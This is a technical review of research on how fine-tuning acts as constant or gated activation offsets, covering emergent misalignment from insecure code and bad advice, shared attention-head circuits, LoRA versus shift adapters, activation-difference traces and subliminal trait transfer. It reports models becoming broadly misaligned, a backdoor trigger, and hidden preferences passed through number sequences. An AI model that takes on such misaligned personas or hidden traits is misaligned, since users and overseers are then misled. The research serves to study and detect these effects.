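*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025, FAR.AI) proposes that a low-rank adapter may spread misalignment because it lacks the capacity to learn something as specific as insecure code, and so has to strengthen a general tendency the model already has. Cundy predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because very small adapters would learn too little and very large ones could learn the task itself.

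He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times each. As the rank increased, the model got steadily better at predicting the insecure code, while average misalignment rose until a rank of around 50 and then fell. This matches the prediction, but the misalignment rate was only about 2%, and two of the questions accounted for most of the effect. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at the highest ranks, which a lack of room can't easily explain.

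Drake and Eberstadt got a larger effect with a different shape in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Here the smallest adapter caused the most misalignment, and full fine-tuning on the same data caused almost none (0.3%). In the 14- and 7-billion-parameter versions, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. The only finding the two studies share is that very large adapters trained on insecure code cause less misalignment than some smaller ones.

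Bad medical advice is an exception to this pattern. Full fine-tuning on it made about 22% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers misaligned, even though nothing limited the rank of the weight change. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of that change, misalignment rose steadily with the number of components, so the change does not reduce to one direction in the weights. They suggest that bad medical advice is already close to general misbehavior inside the model, while insecure code is further away and a model with enough capacity can learn it separately. The apparent harmfulness of the training answers is a poor measure of this closeness. The sports advice received much higher independent harm ratings than the medical advice, but training on it made only 6.4% of answers misaligned.

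The misalignment direction's importance to the training loss was a better predictor. It ranked four training sets in the correct order of misalignment, but a random ordering would do so one time in 24.

In one experiment, the researchers fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting the misalignment direction from its hidden states. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while subtracting random directions of the same size didn't raise them. An offset account predicts this. If fitting the training data requires an offset of strength *c* and the researchers subtract *s* at every step, the weights must learn an offset of *c* + *s*, and the extra *s* remains when the subtraction stops.

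Drake and Eberstadt also steered *toward* the direction while training on insecure code, and found no broad misalignment afterwards. They take this as evidence that the spread of misalignment involves more than movement along one direction. But the same arithmetic predicts this result if they switched the steering off for testing. The added vector already acts as an offset during training, so the weights need to learn only *c* − *s*.

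### Do the models share a circuit?

Different fine-tuned models could produce similar directions through different circuits. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared circuits in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with rank-32 adapters on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

They first computed each model's misalignment direction from 50 pairs of answers. At layer 23, fine-tuning moved the hidden state toward that direction on all ten prompts they checked, raising the cosine similarity by 0.07 to 0.09 on average. They measured this offset at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it can't be a response to a harmful answer in progress.

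Next they copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original, and ranked all 368 heads below layer 23 by how far this moved the hidden state toward the direction. Three heads, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, were among the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, it would be very unlikely for even one head to be in all three top fives.

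To test whether the heads matter for behavior, they replaced the output of each model's top five with what the original model would have produced:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. On average, a head output from another model restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

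So the models converge on some of the components that produce the shift as well as on its direction. But replacing the heads left much of the misalignment in place, particularly in the medical model, and a replaced head may only have been passing on changes from earlier layers. The evaluation used only nine prompts. All 50 answer pairs came from the medical model, which may have made the three directions look more alike than they are. Since the models share their original weights, any change of this kind might naturally go through the same heads.

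### Why the broad solution wins

One explanation is that the original model already has a direction that makes bad advice more likely, and strengthening it takes a smaller change than building something specific to medicine. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning schedules. None gave clearly better general behavior for the same or a lower training loss. On the larger question sets, the biggest such difference was about two to five points out of 100. Usually, the better a model had learned the bad advice, the more misaligned it was elsewhere.

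*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that misalignment appears late in training, after the model has nearly finished learning the task, and that only two of 12 open models showed it consistently. The late timing fits less well with the idea that the broad solution is more efficient, since a more efficient solution should appear early. Stopping early avoided much of the misalignment, although it was harder to separate from learning the task with medical data than with insecure code. Perhaps a small offset is enough for the training task and only a larger one affects behavior elsewhere, which would also explain why the toxic persona feature's activation rises before the misaligned behavior appears.

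Rao and colleagues alternated training between risky and safe financial advice. They saw the vectors of a rank-1 adapter turn abruptly only in the first phase, although misalignment rose and fell in later phases too. This casts doubt on an earlier report that such turns occur during training, as if the model were switching solutions.

The persona account adds a description of what the easily learned direction contains. Ease of learning alone doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice should also produce sexism and plans for world domination. A direction learned from villains in fiction and on the web would explain it, because those traits occur together in the text. The account is harder to test on when misalignment appears, because it doesn't limit which prompts should bring out the persona.

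A weak gate would explain that part, and the worked illustration showed why training on a single topic tends to produce one. The low accuracy of the classifiers, the common shift that Zhang and colleagues found, and the shift at the last prompt token all suggest that the gate is weak. Even a rank-1 adapter can read any direction of the hidden state, including one that separates medicine from other topics, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the weak gate. Low rank limits how many different things the adapter can write.

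But a weak gate doesn't explain the content of the misaligned answers either. If the model had learned an offset that meant only "recommend the wrong treatment", a model with an open gate would give bad medical advice in response to unrelated questions, but it wouldn't praise dictators. The explanations are therefore mostly complementary. An existing direction, possibly a persona, supplies the content, and the lack of contrasting examples leaves the gate open.

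The two explanations predict different results when the training data also includes good answers on other topics. If a shortage of capacity forces the model to adopt a bad character, those good answers should either weaken the character on every topic or keep the model from learning the bad advice. If the problem is the gate, the model should keep the same offset and learn to apply it more selectively, as the models trained on poisonous fish recipes seem to have done.

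## One constant vector per layer compared with LoRA

The work on emergent misalignment looked for an offset behind one kind of behavior in a few models. In November 2026, Gröger and colleagues tested how much of fine-tuning in general a constant offset can account for. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 18 models from seven families, ranging from half a billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model learned 17 tasks and nine behaviors:

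- The tasks have labeled answers, such as choosing the topic of a news article, the holding of a court case or the answer to a medical exam question.
- Four behaviors are traits: answering in French, in bullet points, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic.
- Three are transformations: copying the input, returning its last word, and "conditional echo", which means copying the input only when a condition holds.
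- Two are maps: a cipher that replaces the input's first letter, and a table that assigns a word to each letter. Both are arbitrary, so a model can learn them only from the training data.

### Splitting an update into two parts

The vector that an adapter adds at one weight matrix splits, as before, into a shared part and an input-specific part that averages to zero:

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

Here z is the input to the matrix, μ is the average of z over many prompts, and ΔW is the change to the matrix. There is only one way to split ΔWz into a constant c and a part g(z) that averages to zero, because averaging both sides of ΔWz = c + g(z) gives c = ΔWμ.

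The energy of a vector is its squared length. Writing E for the average over prompts,

E‖ΔWz‖² = ‖ΔWμ‖² + E‖ΔW(z − μ)‖²

The cross term drops out because ΔW(z − μ) averages to zero, so the shared part accounts for ‖ΔWμ‖² / E‖ΔWz‖² of the energy. This fraction is 100% for a constant offset and lower otherwise.

This measure can detect a gate, which the 2025 cosine measurements could not. At rank 1, the share equals the square of the gate's mean divided by the sum of that square and the gate's variance. If the gate is 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, all the vectors the adapter adds have the same direction, but the share is only 50%.

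In Gröger and colleagues' trained adapters, the shared part averaged 89% of the energy on both tasks and behaviors. For a rank-1 adapter, this would mean a gate whose standard deviation is about 35% of its mean. On the tasks, the share fell from above 99% in the first tenth of the layers to between 84% and 92% in the last tenth, so the adapters' effect varied most with the input near the end of the network.

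The researchers also measured the differences between the hidden states of the original and adapted models after each layer. These differences vary more because they include the response of the layers in between. On the tasks, their average cosine similarity to their mean was 0.91, and the mean accounted for 83% of their energy. On the behaviors, the figures were 0.84 and 71%. Full fine-tuning gave almost the same result as LoRA on the tasks, with 0.90 and 81%.

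### The random-adapter control

Most of this agreement arises because the prompts have similar hidden states to begin with, not because of training. The random adapters reached a cosine similarity of 0.84 on the tasks, compared with 0.91 for the trained adapters. On the behaviors, the random adapters reached 0.66, compared with 0.84 for the trained ones.

The direction of the shared part depends on training. Gröger and colleagues separately trained one constant vector per layer on each task and compared these vectors with the LoRA adapter's shared part. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 for trained adapters and 0.06 for random ones.

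The shared part can also hold most of the energy without producing much of the behavior. Training the same matrices without a limit on rank raised the shared part to 95% of the energy, but the shared part alone then reproduced less of what the model had learned. In one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, it held 98% of the energy and produced only 2% of the improvement on traits and transformations. A small vector can matter more than a large one if it has a greater effect on later layers.

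### Keeping one part and removing the other

The stronger evidence comes from running the trained adapters with only one of the two parts. To keep only the shared part, the researchers replaced the adapter's output at every matrix with the fixed vector ΔWμ, for every token of the prompt and the answer. To remove the shared part, they subtracted that vector everywhere instead. They then measured how much of the adapter's improvement over the original model survived:

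| Trained on | Only the shared part | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

Across all nine behaviors, the shared part alone kept 86% of the improvement. It did as well on transformations as on traits, even though a transformation requires a different answer to every input. The original model can already copy text or find a last word, so the adapter only has to make it do so. The shared part kept the least, 64%, on the lookup table, presumably because the adapter had to store the table and put some of it in the input-specific part.

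On the tasks, 85% and 61% add up to 146%, so the two parts must overlap in what they do. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose the right answer starts 1 point behind a wrong one and the adapter raises it by 3 points, 1.8 from the shared part and 1.2 from the rest. Either part alone would then put the right answer ahead.

Later layers can also turn an input-specific change into a shared one, even after the researchers have subtracted the shared part at every matrix. For example, a ReLU unit that receives −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest has an average input of zero but an average output of one half.

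The 61% figure also has a problem. The researchers computed μ at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, but subtracted ΔWμ at every token. The adapter adds something else at earlier tokens, so the subtraction there pushes the model in a new direction instead of undoing the adapter's effect. When they computed a separate average for the earlier tokens and subtracted each average only at the tokens it was computed from, the adapters kept 84% of their improvement on the tasks, almost exactly what the shared part keeps by itself. The task results therefore show that a constant is sufficient, but not that the adapters depend on one.

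The traits and maps are better evidence of dependence, since removing the shared part eliminated at least two thirds of their improvement. But the check with separate averages covers only the tasks, and the figures for the behaviors may have the same problem.

The researchers also tried averaging over all the prompt's tokens to get μ, and the shared part alone then kept only 55% of the improvement on traits, down from 87%. At the last token, the adapter adds nearly the same offset from one prompt to the next, but the offset evidently differs between tokens within a prompt, so it can still be gated by position.

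The adapters had most of their effect before the answer began. On six of the tasks and behaviors, an adapter kept 83% of its improvement when it was active only while the model read the prompt and chose its first word, and 12% when it was active only for the rest of the answer. Two of the original models without instruction tuning were exceptions when they learned to talk like a pirate, because they could start in their ordinary voice and switch to pirate speech within a sentence.

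Examples in the prompt work less like a constant offset than training does. Gröger and colleagues gave the models four worked examples instead of an adapter and computed the shared part of the examples' effect, which is the average change they made to the hidden state. Adding this average without the examples kept 64% of their benefit on traits and 46% on transformations. In the same runs, the shared part of a LoRA adapter kept 87% and 89%. The two shared parts were nearly perpendicular at every layer, although the resulting hidden states became more alike in the later layers.

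### Training the constant directly

If a constant vector per layer is sufficient, it should be possible to train one directly. Gröger and colleagues call this a shift adapter. It adds one trained vector to each layer's output at every token of every prompt. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it has about 43,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA.

| Method | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks, 18 models |
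|---|---|
| Original model | 0.620 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 0.745 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 |

The shift adapter was within 0.012 of LoRA on every task. The two methods also learned to answer mostly the same questions. Of the questions that the original model got wrong and one method got right, the other method also got a median of 82% right, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two LoRA runs with different random seeds agreed no better than the two methods did.

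Full fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA can, so its lower score must come from training rather than from a limit on what it can represent. Training conditions may also explain why constant vectors did worse than full fine-tuning in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. Gröger and colleagues chose a learning rate for each model, method and task, and the best rates for the shift adapter differed by a factor of up to 1,000. Using one rate for everything could easily make a constant vector look worse than it is. But the benchmarks also differed, and many of Gröger and colleagues' tasks left little room for improvement, since LoRA raised accuracy by less than 5 points in about a third of the runs.

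A shift adapter gives a 28-layer model 28 vectors, which may all point in different directions, so the adapter's success does not mean that fine-tuning can be reduced to one direction. Keeping only the shared part of a LoRA adapter leaves even more vectors, one for every adapted matrix.

The vectors' effect depended heavily on their strength. Across the nine behaviors, a shift adapter kept at least 90% of its effect when the researchers scaled it to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained size. On the traits, however, the average score was 0.434 at full strength, 0.077 at half strength and 0.015 at a quarter. At double strength it was 0.140, and the pirate and grumpy-critic scores dropped below those of the original model.

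Because the response is so steep, an adapter whose gate varies only moderately can produce a behavior that seems to switch on and off. In the worked illustration with medical questions, one adapter had a gate of 0.82 on unrelated questions, which by these measurements would leave the behavior almost intact. A gate of 0.5 might make the behavior nearly disappear, although half of the offset would remain.

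### Behaviors that depend on the input

Conditional echo is the task in this set most like a trigger, because the model should copy some inputs and not others. With a shift adapter, the model gave exactly the right output on 78% of new inputs, compared with 23% for the best vector extracted from its hidden states without training. A model that copied everything would also be right whenever the condition held, so the 78% doesn't purely measure conditional behavior. Still, the result fits the explanation for the ungated backdoor in Gemma 3 12B, that the original network distinguishes the inputs.

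If that explanation is right, a constant vector should fail when the original network doesn't make the necessary distinction. Gröger and colleagues tested this with lists of made-up words and six rules for assigning each list one of three labels. They first checked whether a linear classifier could predict the correct label from the original model's hidden states.

For three rules, such as one based on the first letter, the classifier reached 77% to 100% accuracy and the shift adapters reached 70% to 100%. For the other three, including one that required counting vowels, both stayed near the chance level of 33%. LoRA can learn at least a little that a constant vector can't. On the vowel rule, a rank-64 LoRA reached 52% and 55% in the two models tested, compared with 36% and 37% for the shift adapters.

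Without this test, the researchers' main claim could be circular. They argue that a constant shift merely puts to use an ability the base model already has. If the only evidence of that ability were that the shift works, no result could disprove the claim. The classifier provides independent evidence. Its accuracy correlated at 0.98 with that of the shift adapters, though a high correlation was likely with three easy rules and three impossible ones.

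A constant vector can also store a limited amount of new information. Shift adapters trained on arbitrary tables answered correctly for 181 of 200 entries on average, but for only 115 of 500, while LoRA got 95% of the 500 entries right. LoRA did rely on its input-specific part for the larger tables. The shared part alone kept 76% of the improvement with 100 entries but 14% with 500. A rank-1 LoRA stored the 500 entries as well as a rank-64 one, so extra directions at each matrix were unnecessary. LoRA's advantage over shift adapters may come from its gates, but it could also come from its size, since even a rank-1 LoRA has nearly 30 times as many trainable parameters.

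*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* compares constant vectors with a LoRA of the same size in image generators. The LoRA had no detectable advantage after reinforcement learning, but it did better when the model had to learn to draw a new subject. For six fictional people, the constant vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness, and the LoRA recovered more. Input-dependence seems to be most useful for adding content that the original model lacks.

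The difference was smaller on AxBench, which tests how well a model can work 500 concepts into its answers. The shift adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914 on a scale from 0 to 2.

### Early checkpoints

Whether a constant vector works also depends on how much pre-training the model has had. Gröger and colleagues studied versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pre-training. They trained each version to answer questions in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Thai and Bengali, and counted how many of 42 scripts it then used in most of its answers. The ranges cover three training runs.

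| Method | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| LoRA, only the shared part | 0 | 37–40 |
| LoRA, shared part removed | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |

In the version of the model trained on 9 billion tokens, LoRA produced the behavior but a constant vector mostly didn't. Neither the shared part of the LoRA adapter nor the other part worked alone, so the behavior required both. After 105 billion tokens, the shared part produced nearly the whole behavior. The same adapter design, trained on the same answers, was therefore close to a constant offset in the later version of the model but quite different from one in the earlier version.

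The later version relied on the shared part even though its adapter could still have varied with the input. Training seems to produce a constant when the original model can do the rest, which would explain why mature models so often give this result. The result may therefore not hold for abilities that a model has barely begun to acquire. In Pythia-12B, a model with different pre-training data, LoRA produced nearly all the scripts at the first checkpoint tested, after 2.1 billion tokens, while a shift adapter produced none. The shift adapter needed about 50 times more pre-training before it came close to LoRA.

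### Vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning

All of these adapters learned from example answers. Reinforcement learning instead lets a model try a problem, rewards it for a correct answer, and leaves the method to the model. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used it to train one constant vector per layer on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They compared the vectors with a rank-4 LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using the same kind of reward:

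| Model | Problems | Original | Constant vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
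| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

Constant vectors produced most of the improvement in every case. But LoRA beat them by 2 to 6 points in six of the eight comparisons, and both exceptions involve the model that was already instruction-tuned. In the five cases where the vectors were more than 5 points behind full fine-tuning, LoRA closed 43% to 84% of the gap. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds. That control could come from its gates or from its additional directions, and the comparison cannot show which.

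The researchers conclude that the original models already had the reasoning skills. An answer counted only if the model put it in a particular kind of box, so a model that solved a problem but didn't use the box got no credit. Some of the improvement over the very low starting scores is therefore likely to be in formatting rather than reasoning.

In a follow-up on what such vectors do, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained constant vectors at all layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model with these vectors averaged 42.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.8% for full fine-tuning. The original model scored 14.3% when it sampled words in proportion to their probabilities, as the trained models did, and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely word. Removing the randomness from the original model's word choice therefore produced more than a third of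 the improvement that the vectors did.

A single vector at the last layer raised the score from 14.3% to 29.4%. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about three quarters of the improvement. The researchers added the vector at every token, but it had its largest effect on the first, where "To" was already a plausible choice.

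In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step", and adding it to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector when the model always chose its most likely word. The researchers suggest that the vector also disturbed the rest of the answer because it stayed on after the first word. If so, the lack of a gate made the vector less effective.

The follow-up also measured how much the later layers distort a constant vector. One layer after the researchers added the vector, the resulting changes on different tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their average. In later layers the similarity fell, in some cases to little more than 0.3, and then rose again near the final layers.

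### What a constant can do and what fine-tuning did

The image-generator study shows that a constant vector can imitate a fine-tuned model while bearing little resemblance to the change that fine-tuning made. The study first averaged the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the hidden states, and added these averages to the original model. This recovered 21.5% of the improvement for a model that had learned to write text in its pictures. The study then trained constant vectors to imitate the tuned model's output, and these recovered 94.4%. Nearly all of that improvement remained after removing the part of the trained vectors that pointed along the averages.

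The tuned image model therefore did something that its average change did not capture, even though a different constant could achieve almost the same result. The trained shift adapter and the mathematics vectors likewise show only what a constant *can* do in a language model. The experiments that kept only the shared part of a trained LoRA adapter are more informative about what fine-tuning did, because they used the adapter's own average.

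### Which inputs the average covers

Those experiments still leave open whether μ would work on other kinds of prompts, which matters most for how far a behavior spreads. Gröger and colleagues calculated μ from new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. For an adapter trained on court cases, they averaged over new court cases and tested the result on more court cases.

In the worked illustration, the read vector (0.05, 0.5) gave a gate of 1 on every medical question and 0 on everything else. On medical questions alone, the shared part of that adapter would hold 100% of the energy, and replacing the adapter with its average would change nothing. On an equal mix of medical and other questions, the share would be 50%. This study's measurements cannot distinguish such an adapter from one that adds the same vector to everything. Kunda and colleagues' error bound for constant vectors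 also implies that a high share is easier to reach on a narrow set of prompts.

The traits cover a wider range of inputs. Their prompts were short, general instructions on many subjects, so an adapter that made a model talk like a pirate must have added much the same vector across many topics. But the training data covered the same range, and every example in it called for pirate speech, so training never required the adapter's gate to stay closed.

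The researchers ran each shift adapter on the 16 tasks it had not been trained on. A shift adapter has no gate, so its vectors were present at full strength. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points on the adapter's own task and fell by an average of 0.4 points on the others, the same drop as with random vectors of equal length. An offset can therefore be present on every input and barely change the average score on other tasks. But multiple-choice accuracy would not reveal a change in tone or a new willingness to give harmful advice. Because a shift adapter is constant by design, these results also cannot show whether a LoRA adapter's offset would be present on other tasks. Testing that requires running the LoRA-tuned model on text unrelated to its training.

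## Fine-tuning traces on unrelated text

If a fine-tuned model's gate were shut outside the training domain, its hidden states on unrelated text would match the original model's. Gröger and colleagues didn't run their adapters on such text, but a year earlier Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) had run other fine-tuned models on it for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They could often work out what a model had been trained on from the differences between its activations and the original model's on unrelated text.

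### The activation difference lens

"Activation" is another word for a hidden state here. Minder and colleagues run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 passages of web text and record the hidden states at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position *j*, they average the difference over all passages:

δⱼ = mean of (h_fine-tuned − h_original) at position *j*

Averaging over passages cancels changes that vary between them and keeps what fine-tuning adds to every passage. For a single gated offset, δⱼ is the offset times the average gate.

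Two existing tools turn these vectors into words. The logit lens feeds a vector directly into the model's last step, which converts hidden states into scores for the next token. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats words ("man → man") and ends with a question mark. It replaces the hidden state at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector, and the model then tends to produce words the vector encodes. Patchscope worked better. At the most informative of the five positions, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. For a model trained on false cake-baking tips, the top tokens included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "art".

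The researchers also add the vectors to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answers ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained on risky financial advice responds with a pitch for high-growth stocks. In general, the steered answers closely resemble the training data. Because this steering amplifies a change the model already contains, it doesn't show that the vectors alone would produce the behavior in the original model.

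The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Kind of model | Number | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents about cake baking, Roman concrete, a drug approval, an abortion vote or a code comment |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical, sports or financial advice |
| Taboo | 6 | A guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word |
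| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences from a model that loves cats |

To measure how informative the traces are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also ask both models five questions. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the traces. Another model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more required some specific details. For the false-fact models, a description could earn a 4 by giving about a quarter of the key facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly. The agent with the traces scored at least 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them. The thirtyfold ratio is imprecise because the agent without the traces almost never succeeded.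 With GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent, the rates were 60% with the traces and 6% without them.

### How far open is the gate?

The first five tokens of a passage reveal little about its topic, so a gate that responds to topic would have almost nothing to respond to. Minder and colleagues therefore looked at positions up to the 128th token. Later positions generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, but still carried some. We would expect this if the gate partly closes as the topic becomes clear.

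Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the size of the change directly. They compared 20 taboo models built from each of four chat models with the originals, both on prompts about the secret word and on neutral prompts. Their measure is a squared distance between hidden states, where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model. If the whole change were a single gated offset, the square root of the ratio would give the relative size of the gate:

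| Original model | Shift on taboo prompts | Shift on neutral prompts | Implied gate on neutral prompts (taboo prompts = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.088 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | 0.097 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | 0.101 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | 0.177 | 0.50 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the measure counts changes in every direction, but it suggests the gate is about half open on neutral prompts. That fits neither a constant offset nor a closed gate.

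The secret word was easiest to recover from tokens before the user's message, such as those in the system prompt. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden states at these tokens don't depend on what the user asks. An offset there is present in every conversation that starts the same way, and attention can carry it to later tokens.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set is about the same subject, so a model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time. As in the worked example with medical questions, the training data contains no text on which an open gate would increase the loss.

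They tested this by undoing the change along δ alone. At each token, they replaced the fine-tuned hidden state with

P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ and I − P keeps the rest. In all three models tested, this made predictions worse on the training documents. On web text, it made them better in two of the models. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they got slightly worse, but replacing other directions had a similar effect. So in two of the three models, a direction that helps on the training topic interferes with the processing of other text, as a leaking offset should.

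If uniform data is the cause, mixing in other text should weaken the trace. The researchers added web text to the 40,000 training documents. Adding one web document for every ten training documents substantially reduced the trace. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. With twice as much web text as training documents, steering with δ barely made the answers more like the training data. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace largely disappeared with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Part of that reduction may therefore come from weaker learning rather than a more selective gate.

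After mixing, undoing the change along δ also did about half as much damage on the training documents. The model may rely less on the offset, or the gate may have closed on web text. If the gate closed, an average over web text would no longer point along the offset, and the test would not detect the offset.

Mixing doesn't remove the trace completely. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' output scores instead of their hidden states. It listed the tokens whose scores had risen most at each position in ordinary text, then counted which appeared most often. This method found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every mixing ratio, including two web documents per training document. The lens can therefore miss a trace that is still present in the output scores.

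Kocher and colleagues also studied a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and Python comments. The tokens with raised scores fell into groups whose strength varied with context. One group was about baking and another about programming, which suggests several offsets with different gates. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, like the headings in the synthetic documents, so some of the trace came from the format of the training data rather than its subject.

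### Does ordinary fine-tuning leave the same trace?

Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace when they compared three chat models with the same models before chat training. They also examined three image-and-text models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical images, food or satellite pictures. Those training sets were less uniform, and the traces were faint, but the agent still did better with only the traces than another agent did with 50 questions and no traces. They conclude that strong traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning, and that the models in their main tests therefore don't represent ordinary chat models well.

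Full fine-tuning on the false facts left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA, so low-rank training isn't the explanation. The agent also identified the false facts about as well when the researchers compared the final models with the versions from before chat training, so that the difference included this much broader training as well as the narrow fine-tuning.

But a constant offset need not leave a readable trace. The lens works when the average change corresponds to recognizable words, and "cake" is easier to recognize than "behaves like an assistant". Drake and Eberstadt found a large average change shared by secure and insecure code, with no obvious topic. Chat training could add an equally uniform offset that these tools can't translate into words. The uniformity of the artificial datasets probably explains why their traces are so legible, but how much of a trace ordinary fine-tuning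 leaves on unrelated text remains an open question.

### Subliminal learning

The cat-loving model is a stranger case, because its training data never mentioned cats. It is an example of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance with a system prompt telling it to love cats.
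2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as requests to continue a sequence of numbers.
3. A student model trains on those requests and answers.
4. The researchers ask the student about the trait, for instance by asking for its favorite animal.

The student often inherits the preference, even when researchers keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers. The transfer is most reliable when the teacher and the student start from the same model.

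*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes most of the effect to a single vector. The teacher's vector is the average change that the system prompt makes to the hidden states, and the student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes. The two vectors align. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers almost entirely prevented the trait from transferring, and adding it to a teacher without the system prompt was enough to transfer the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the trait, but not all of it.

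Number sequences can transmit a love of cats because the steering vector that makes the teacher more likely to mention cats also slightly changes which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student that starts from the same weights can match the altered numbers by learning the same vector, which then affects its answers about animals too. In another model, the vector for cats affects numbers differently. For example, vectors from OLMo-3-7B made that model worse at predicting the number sequences of a cat-loving Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the training gradients on such data correlate with the teacher's steering vector, which might let developers check data before using it.

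The most relevant result for the gated-offset hypothesis is that students can acquire a teacher's hidden-state shift without showing a recognizable trait. When the study steered teachers with random vectors and trained students on their number sequences, the students' hidden states shifted in the same way as the teachers' did, and the students became better at predicting those teachers' output. No recognizable trait appeared because the vectors had no recognizable meaning. Similarly, for four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), steering the original model with the teacher's vector never produced the preference, and students didn't acquire it either. Across 16 animals, the strength of this steering effect predicted fairly well which preferences would transfer (a correlation of 0.75).

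### A gate that opens at the model's name

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of a gate. The students were trained under Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by identifying the model as Qwen. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

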